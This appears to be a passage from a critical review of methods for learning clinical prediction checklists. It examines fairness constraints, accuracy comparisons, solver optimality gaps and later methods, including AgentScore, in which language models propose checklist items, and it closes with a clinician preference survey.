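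If these numbers are right, the first checklist flagged all six Black women who survived, and the second flagged five. That difference of one patient accounts for about 17 of the 24 percentage points by which the gap with White men narrowed. The other seven came from four more false positives among White men, which didn't help any Black women.

The changes in FNR are just as fragile. The number of missed deaths fell from five to three among Black men and rose from two to four among Black women. Each checklist therefore missed seven of the 16 deaths among Black patients. Across the whole test set, the first checklist made 124 mistakes and the second made 123, so the fairness constraints had almost no effect on test accuracy.

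With four misses in eight deaths, the true FNR for Black women could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. If it were exactly 20%, a checklist would still miss at least four of eight deaths about 6% of the time. At the same rate, it would miss at least seven of 16 deaths among Black patients about 3% of the time. This suggests that the true FNR for Black patients is above the cap, but the evidence is weaker than a 3% probability would normally be, because the calculation singles them out after the results were known.

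One reason to expect worse results on new patients is that the solver searches for checklists that satisfy the limits on the training data, and some do so by chance. Chance matters more in small groups, where one or two patients can determine whether a checklist meets the limits.

Zhang and colleagues argue that checklists are so simple that a change in training error reliably predicts the change in test error. The kidney results give this argument little support when fairness constraints are added. The overall FPR rose by 8.3 points on the training data but by only 2.5 points on the test data, and the FNR for Black women fell on the training data but doubled on the test data.

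A developer could set a stricter cap in training, such as 15%, to leave a margin for new patients. Checking that the margin is wide enough would still take far more data, because a hospital would need roughly 250 deaths in each group to estimate an FNR of about 20% to within five percentage points.

### Simplicity and inequity

Zhang and colleagues describe the disparities of their first checklist as consistent with a tendency of simpler models to treat groups unequally. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue mathematically for a link between simplicity and inequity in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. They consider an institution that admits some fraction of its applicants, who each belong to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. Merit depends on certain facts about an applicant, not on their group, but the combinations of facts that bring high merit are less common in the disadvantaged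 group. A simple model ignores some of these facts and gives all applicants who match on the rest the same score, their average merit.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a better rule always exists. At every admission rate, the average merit of those admitted and the share who come from the disadvantaged group are at least as high under this rule. At some rate, both are strictly higher.

A college that looks at grades and ignores essays shows how this works. Suppose applicants are strong only if they have both good grades and a good essay. Each group has 1,000 applicants. In the advantaged group, 900 have good grades, and 720 of those also have a good essay. In the disadvantaged group, 100 have good grades, and 20 of those also have a good essay. If the college picks 500 at random from the 1,000 applicants with good grades, it can expect 370 strong students and 50 from the disadvantaged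 group. If it first admits the 20 strong disadvantaged applicants and then picks 480 at random from the remaining 980 with good grades, it can expect about 373 strong students and 59 from the disadvantaged group.

The improved rule uses group membership, since advantaged applicants with the same grades and essays are still not guaranteed admission. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also show that ignoring facts about applicants creates an incentive to favor the advantaged group. Among applicants with good grades, 80% of the advantaged group have a good essay, compared with 20% of the disadvantaged group. A college that wants only strong students but cannot see the essays would prefer advantaged applicants. If it read the essays, it would have no reason to consider group membership. Jin and Ghassemi note in *Multimodal Checklists for Fair Clinical Decision Support* that some medical risk scores already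 include race.

Their main definition of a simple model covers short decision trees but not checklists, because a checklist treats patients alike even when different items apply to them. A more general version of the proof covers any rule that ignores group membership and treats people of different merit alike, including both kidney checklists, neither of which has an item for sex or race.

The theorem still has little bearing on the kidney results. Its measure of equity is the share of places that go to the disadvantaged group, whereas Zhang and colleagues compare error rates. A prediction of death is also not a benefit like a college place. The theorem also shows only that some more complex rule would be better, so a complex model that a hospital actually trains could be less fair than the checklist.

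### The objection to levelling down

One way to make error rates equal is to make more mistakes in the group that had fewer. If a cancer test misses 10% of cases in one group and 30% in another, raising the first rate to 30% would remove the gap without helping anyone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, calls this "levelling down" and argues that many common fairness measures lead to it.

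Zhang and Ghassemi found the same pattern in chest X-rays. Their 2022 paper, *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared nine methods for making the classifiers fairer. The methods that achieved equal performance across groups did so by worsening performance for every group. Methods that aimed to improve results for the worst-off group did no better than balancing the training data. They recommend looking for the source of the bias in the data where possible.

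Adding fairness constraints to the kidney checklist caused some levelling down. In training, the gap in FPR between Black and White women narrowed mostly because the rate for White women rose by 15.1 points. The rate for Black women, the highest of any group, fell by only 2.7 points. But the training FNR fell in all six groups, including from 33.3% to 12.5% for Black men. A clinic that cares mainly about missed deaths might accept the extra false alarms.

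The objection applies much less to the FNR caps than to the limits on differences. Raising one group's FNR never helps another group meet its cap. A checklist that misses fewer deaths may raise more false alarms, but more false alarms do not by themselves help it meet the caps. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell themselves favor "minimum rate constraints", which set a minimum standard for every group and work much like these caps. A hospital could keep the six caps and drop the 30 limits on differences. Zhang and colleagues tested both together, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the rise in FPR came from each.

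In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) gives another reason to defend fairness adjustments. An adjustment that lowers measured accuracy may not make decisions worse, because the outcome a model predicts is an imperfect proxy for what people care about. The kidney task has this weakness, since it counts a patient who dies a week after leaving hospital as a survivor. But this only shows that the measured loss of accuracy could be misleading. To show that the fairness constraints improve decisions, researchers would need a better outcome, such as survival after 90 days.

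In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) doubts that the statistical properties of algorithms are more than loosely connected to what happens to people. For the kidney checklist, the connection depends on how doctors respond when it flags a patient. Equal error rates will change little if doctors ignore most flags, and they will not produce equal care if doctors respond differently to flags for Black and White patients.

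### Fairness limits in later checklists

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied fairness constraints to a wider set of problems in *Fair Multimodal Checklists for Interpretable Clinical Time Series Prediction*. They learned checklists for 13 conditions from the vital signs of intensive-care patients in the MIMIC-IV database. They also added medical images and shapelets, which are short patterns in a series of measurements. Both additions could improve predictions significantly. The checklists with explicit fairness constraints met their fairness targets but predicted the conditions less well.

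*Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2024) describes a method that replaces such constraints with a penalty for unfairness in the training objective. The penalty significantly reduced the performance gaps between groups, but it sets no fixed limit on them, so a checklist can still have a large gap if closing it would reduce accuracy too much.

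## Accuracy on seven clinical tasks and in later comparisons

Zhang and colleagues compared their checklists with other models on seven tasks, including PTSD and kidney failure. Three others were predicting heart disease, readmission within 30 days, and ADHD from a five-question form. The last two were predicting death in hospital, one for patients in cardiogenic shock, when the heart cannot supply the organs with enough blood, and one for patients who had spent more than 48 hours in intensive care. The data sets ranged from 303 patients for heart disease to 21,139 for intensive care.

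Each checklist could have at most eight items, with no more than one per measurement, and the solver ran for at most 60 minutes. Zhang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, holding back a different fifth of the data for testing each time. They also oversampled the smaller class, copying its patients until both classes were the same size.

The main comparison was with unit weighting, a shortcut that turns a fitted regression into a count. Logistic regression and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, could use every candidate item and gave a rough idea of the lowest achievable error. The table shows average test errors and the checklist's optimality gap as percentages, using adaptive binarization.

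| Task | Checklist | Unit weighting | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| PTSD | 8.7 | 10.2 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Heart disease | 16.7 | 16.1 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 54.5 |
| Death, cardiogenic shock | 22.6 | 23.0 | 21.6 | 26.3 | 83.2 |
| Death, intensive care | 29.2 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 80.4 |
| Death, kidney failure | 33.8 | 37.9 | 30.9 | 25.3 | 82.4 |
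| Readmission | 33.9 | 34.2 | 33.0 | 36.6 | 73.4 |

The learned checklist had a lower training error than unit weighting on all seven tasks. Zhang and colleagues report a lower test error on five of the seven, because they compare each method's better result from two ways of making items. The alternative way used a single cut-off at the median, and with it unit weighting had an error of 33.2% on kidney failure, slightly lower than the checklist's 33.3%. The 33.2% may come from a single fold, because it is also listed as both the lowest and the highest error of the five folds, which is hardly possible with five different test sets.

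Most of the margins are small. On heart disease, unit weighting's lead is about two records out of 330, and the checklist's leads on readmission and cardiogenic shock are below half a percentage point. Predicting intensive-care deaths was the only task on which the checklist won by a wide margin whichever cut-offs the methods used.

The advantage also depends on adaptive binarization. With median cut-offs, the learned checklist never had a higher training error than unit weighting, but it had a higher test error on six of the seven tasks, though the difference was 1.1 percentage points or less on five of them. Optimizing the checklist helped little when the candidate items were poor. Letting the solver choose among several cut-offs reduced the learned checklist's test error on ADHD from 17.1% to 0.5%.

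Zhang and colleagues also write that their fast greedy heuristic outperforms existing ways of fitting checklists, but their results contradict this. When each method used its better binarization, unit weighting had a lower test error than the heuristic on every task. The heuristic may still give the solver a useful starting point.

### The cost of simplicity

The checklist did slightly better than both complex models on heart disease and was within a point of logistic regression on readmission. It was 4.2 points worse than logistic regression on intensive-care deaths and 8.5 points worse than XGBoost on kidney failure. Its error on PTSD was nearly twice that of XGBoost.

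However, XGBoost's error is not a reliable lower bound on the error achievable for each task. On cardiogenic shock, it had a training error of 6.4% and a test error of 26.3%, a clear sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues varied only tree depth and left the other settings at their defaults. A better-tuned version might have beaten the checklists on more tasks.

The ADHD result is weak evidence of how well a checklist would diagnose ADHD from patient records. The checklist uses all five questions and flags anyone who answers "sometimes" or more often to at least two of them. Its error is only 0.5%, perhaps because the ADHD label itself came largely from these answers.

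The heart disease checklist counts female sex, a cholesterol level of 255.4 or lower, and little exercise-induced change on an ECG as signs of disease. These usually suggest that a person does not have heart disease, so the labels in the data set are probably reversed. If so, the printed checklist identifies people without heart disease, although its error rate is the same.

### What the solver proved

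The word "optimal" in the paper's title describes the integer program's goal. With adaptive binarization, the solver proved that it had found the best checklist only for ADHD, which had just 20 candidate items. On the other six tasks, it stopped with optimality gaps between 54.5% and 83.2%.

For heart disease, the checklist's training error was 13.6%, or 45 mistakes in 330 records after oversampling. The solver's gap of 54.5% means only that no allowed checklist has a training error below about 6.2%. Zhang and colleagues infer from this gap that a checklist with an error of 6.2% may exist. But such a checklist would make fewer training mistakes than XGBoost, whose training error was 9.7%, so the bound is probably far too optimistic. A clinic that needed an error below 10% could not tell from this result whether to keep searching.

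With median cut-offs, the solver proved its PTSD checklist optimal, at a training error of 8.2%. It did not prove the adaptive checklist optimal, leaving a gap of 66.5%, but that checklist had a lower training error of 5.6% because the proof for the median checklist covered only a small set of weak candidates.

Optbinning, another method for choosing the candidate cut-offs, did no better overall. On intensive-care deaths, it left the solver with an optimality gap of 100%, meaning the solver had not ruled out a checklist that makes no mistakes.

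### Errors on balanced data

On balanced data, the error rate is the average of the FNR and the FPR, and guessing gives 50%. Hospital data are rarely balanced, however. In the intensive-care data, 13.2% of the patients died, so predicting that everyone would survive would be wrong only 13.2% of the time. That is less than half the checklist's error of 29.2%, but the prediction would be useless because it would miss every death.

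Zhang and colleagues do not report the checklist's FNR and FPR separately for this task. Suppose both were 29.2%, so that sensitivity (the share of deaths it catches) and specificity (the share of survivors it clears) were both 70.8%. Among 1,000 patients, 132 would die. The checklist would flag about 93 of them, along with about 253 of the 868 survivors. About 27% of the flagged patients would die, compared with about 6% of the others. That could help a ward decide whom to watch more closely, although most flagged patients would survive.

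Oversampling can also spoil a test if it is done before the data are split. Each death in the intensive-care data had to appear six or seven times to match the number of survivors, so splitting afterward would have left a copy of nearly every test-fold death in the training data. Zhang and colleagues do not say which step came first, but XGBoost's results suggest that copies of the same death stayed on the same side of the split. Its training error on this task was 4.6%, so it would easily have classified copied deaths correctly. Its test error of 28.0% would then mean that it misclassified more than half of the survivors, which is implausible for a model that fitted its training data so well.

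### Learning cut-offs, images and text

The Vector Institute, where Morris and Ghassemi were faculty members, gave the paper its first public notice. Gormely called the paper "notable" and published a plain-language summary, but did not assess the results. Four anonymous reviewers commented on the paper for NeurIPS, but the conference's listing does not include their reviews, so later research that used the method as a baseline is more informative about the paper's reception.

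In *Learning predictive checklists from continuous medical data*, Makhija, de Brouwer and Krishnan (2022) made the cut-offs unknowns in the program. The solver can set an age cut-off anywhere, instead of choosing between "age 50 or over" and "age 66 or over". They tested this on predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using intensive-care records from three hospitals. Only 8% of the patients had sepsis, so they drew five samples of 2,200 patients in which about 37% had it.

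Their checklist detected 40% of the sepsis cases, compared with 12% for the 2021 method. Its false positive rate was also higher, at 21% compared with 7%. Its accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 63.0% for the 2021 method and 62.8% for predicting that nobody had sepsis.

The comparison put the 2021 method at a disadvantage. Makhija and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and gave it one cut-off per measurement, at the mean, although adaptive binarization would have let it choose among several. They report that most of the cut-offs their own program learned were close to the mean, with two clear exceptions. Giving the 2021 method a few more candidate cut-offs for those two measurements might have closed much of the gap.

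The same researchers later built ProbChecklist, described in *Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming*, which learns items from images, time series and clinical notes. A neural network processes each kind of data and gives every item a probability of applying. The method then calculates the probability that at least M items apply. If three items have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and M is 2, the probability of a positive prediction is about 0.80. This probability changes smoothly with the item probabilities, so the usual training method for neural networks can adjust the items to make correct predictions more likely, which it can't do with an integer program. After training, a cut-off turns each item's probability into a check or a blank.

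In predicting deaths in intensive care, ProbChecklist was 77.6% accurate, compared with 75.5% for the 2021 method, again with cut-offs only at the means. ProbChecklist used 20 items, while the older method used about four. In medical abstracts, it detected 62% of tumor cases, while the 2021 method, working from the output of a language model, detected 20%. On tabular sepsis data, which the older methods can use without a language model, ProbChecklist was no more accurate than they were.

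The drawback is that an item no longer has an obvious meaning. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers had to inspect heat maps to work out that one item seemed to detect a horizontal line or slight curve in the upper half of the image. Items learned from text are easier to describe, as the presence of some words and the absence of others. In both cases a computer has to decide whether the item applies, so a nurse can no longer complete the checklist on paper.

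### Items proposed by language models

AgentScore creates items automatically and keeps them readable. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, point out that the 2021 method can only select from items someone has already prepared. If heart rate divided by blood pressure is a good warning sign, an analyst has to think of it and add it to the data.

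In AgentScore, a large language model (GPT-5 in the main experiments) proposes items using a fixed set of forms, including cut-offs, ranges, ratios and changes over time. The model receives summary statistics and the names of the measurements, but no individual patient records. A program then tests each proposed item on the data. An item passes if it separates patients with and without the outcome reasonably well by itself and does not largely duplicate an accepted item.

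A second language model can filter out items that make no clinical sense. A third builds a checklist of up to six items and revises it over several rounds, receiving a new performance score each time. The program keeps the version that scores best on validation data, and it also sets M. One of the resulting checklists predicts that a patient will need drugs to raise blood pressure if at least two of four items apply: a breathing tube or ventilator, a heart rate at least 1.5 times the mean blood pressure, high blood urea nitrogen, and a high white blood cell count.

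When the researchers let a language model write checklists without the tests, the average AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.71 for the full method. An AUC of 0.5 means a score ranks patients no better than chance.

Across eight tasks from two hospital databases, AgentScore averaged 0.71, compared with 0.72 for ordinary logistic regression, 0.68 for FasterRisk, 0.66 for RiskSLIM and 0.62 for the 2021 checklist method. FasterRisk, which Liu and colleagues published in 2022, learns scoring systems like RiskSLIM's but uses an approximate search. Both methods normally give items different whole-number points, but Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues limited the points to −1, 0 and 1 for this comparison, so the results do not measure either method's accuracy in its usual form.

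The next table compares AgentScore with two versions of the 2021 method, the first using its own candidate items and the second using the items that AgentScore had proposed and accepted.

| Task | Patients with outcome | 2021 method | 2021 solver, AgentScore items | AgentScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay, pneumonia | 46.2% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Long stay, lung cancer | 44.6% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
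| Long stay, chronic lung disease | 42.0% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Long stay, intensive care | 25.3% | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Acute kidney injury | 13.4% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 10.7% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Death, atrial fibrillation | 5.4% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Death, heart failure | 5.0% | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| **Average** | | **0.62** | **0.65** | **0.71** |

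The 2021 method beat AgentScore only on the three tasks where the classes are nearly balanced, probably because of its objective. By default, the solver minimizes the number of mistakes, so flagging another group of patients helps only if more than half of them have the outcome. When 5% of patients die, few groups meet that condition, and a checklist that flags almost nobody makes few mistakes. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by oversampling, and giving false positives a lower weight W would have a similar effect. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues used the official code with at most six items for their baseline, and they describe neither step.

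AgentScore, by contrast, selects items and checklists by AUC, which the researchers also used to compare the methods. They calculated AgentScore's AUC from the number of checked items but do not explain how they calculated it for the 2021 checklists. If they used only the yes-or-no predictions, they ignored the number of checked items and probably understated those checklists' AUC.

Imbalance cannot be the whole explanation. In a separate test, the researchers trained AgentScore and the 2021 method on intensive-care patients from one hospital and predicted deaths at another. Only about 14% of the patients died, yet the 2021 method had the higher AUC, 0.76 against 0.74. For deaths from cystic fibrosis, with training data from the United Kingdom and test data from Canada, AgentScore's AUC was 0.60 and the 2021 method's was 0.45, worse than chance.

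The candidate items also affect the scores. AgentScore could use changes over time, while methods that don't handle time series received only the last value of each measurement. Giving AgentScore's items to the 2021 solver raised its average from 0.62 to 0.65. Its score rose by 0.13 on heart failure but fell by 0.08 on pneumonia. AgentScore's remaining lead of 0.06 must come from how the two methods build a checklist from the same items. Slightly more than half of that lead comes from the task on drugs to raise blood pressure, where the solver scored exactly 0.50. The researchers assigned 0.50 when a method failed to produce a usable model, so failed runs may explain part of this result.

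A fairer test would give both methods the same items and let the 2021 solver minimize errors on balanced data. Until someone runs it, the results are stronger evidence for using language models to propose candidate items than for replacing the solver. AgentScore does not provide an optimality gap and cannot enforce fairness constraints, but it was faster in these experiments, averaging about 50 minutes per fold versus about 83 for the 2021 method. Its language model cost roughly a dollar per fold.

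### What clinicians preferred

Zhang and colleagues warned against adopting a checklist merely because it looks interpretable, and pointed to user studies as the way to check claims of interpretability. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues began to test such claims by asking 18 clinicians from six countries to compare four AgentScore checklists with four FasterRisk scores. They told the clinicians to assume that both predicted equally well.

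The 18 clinicians judged the AgentScore checklist easier to use at the bedside in 71% of the comparisons and preferred to deploy it in 81%. Overall, 12 preferred AgentScore, one preferred FasterRisk and five chose neither. The significance tests overstate the strength of this evidence because they treat each clinician's four answers as independent.

Several clinicians objected to the arithmetic in the FasterRisk scores, which gave some items three or five points. The accuracy comparison had used a simpler version of FasterRisk that did not allow such points, so the comparisons of accuracy and ease of use tested different versions.

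The clinicians did not see any checklists from the 2021 method, so the survey cannot show whether they would prefer AgentScore's items to those the 2021 solver selects. It does offer some support for checklists in general, because the 2021 checklists also give every item one point and the objection to arithmetic would not apply to them. The survey recorded opinions about printed examples. Nobody timed the clinicians, counted their scoring errors or observed whether a checklist changed their decisions about patients.
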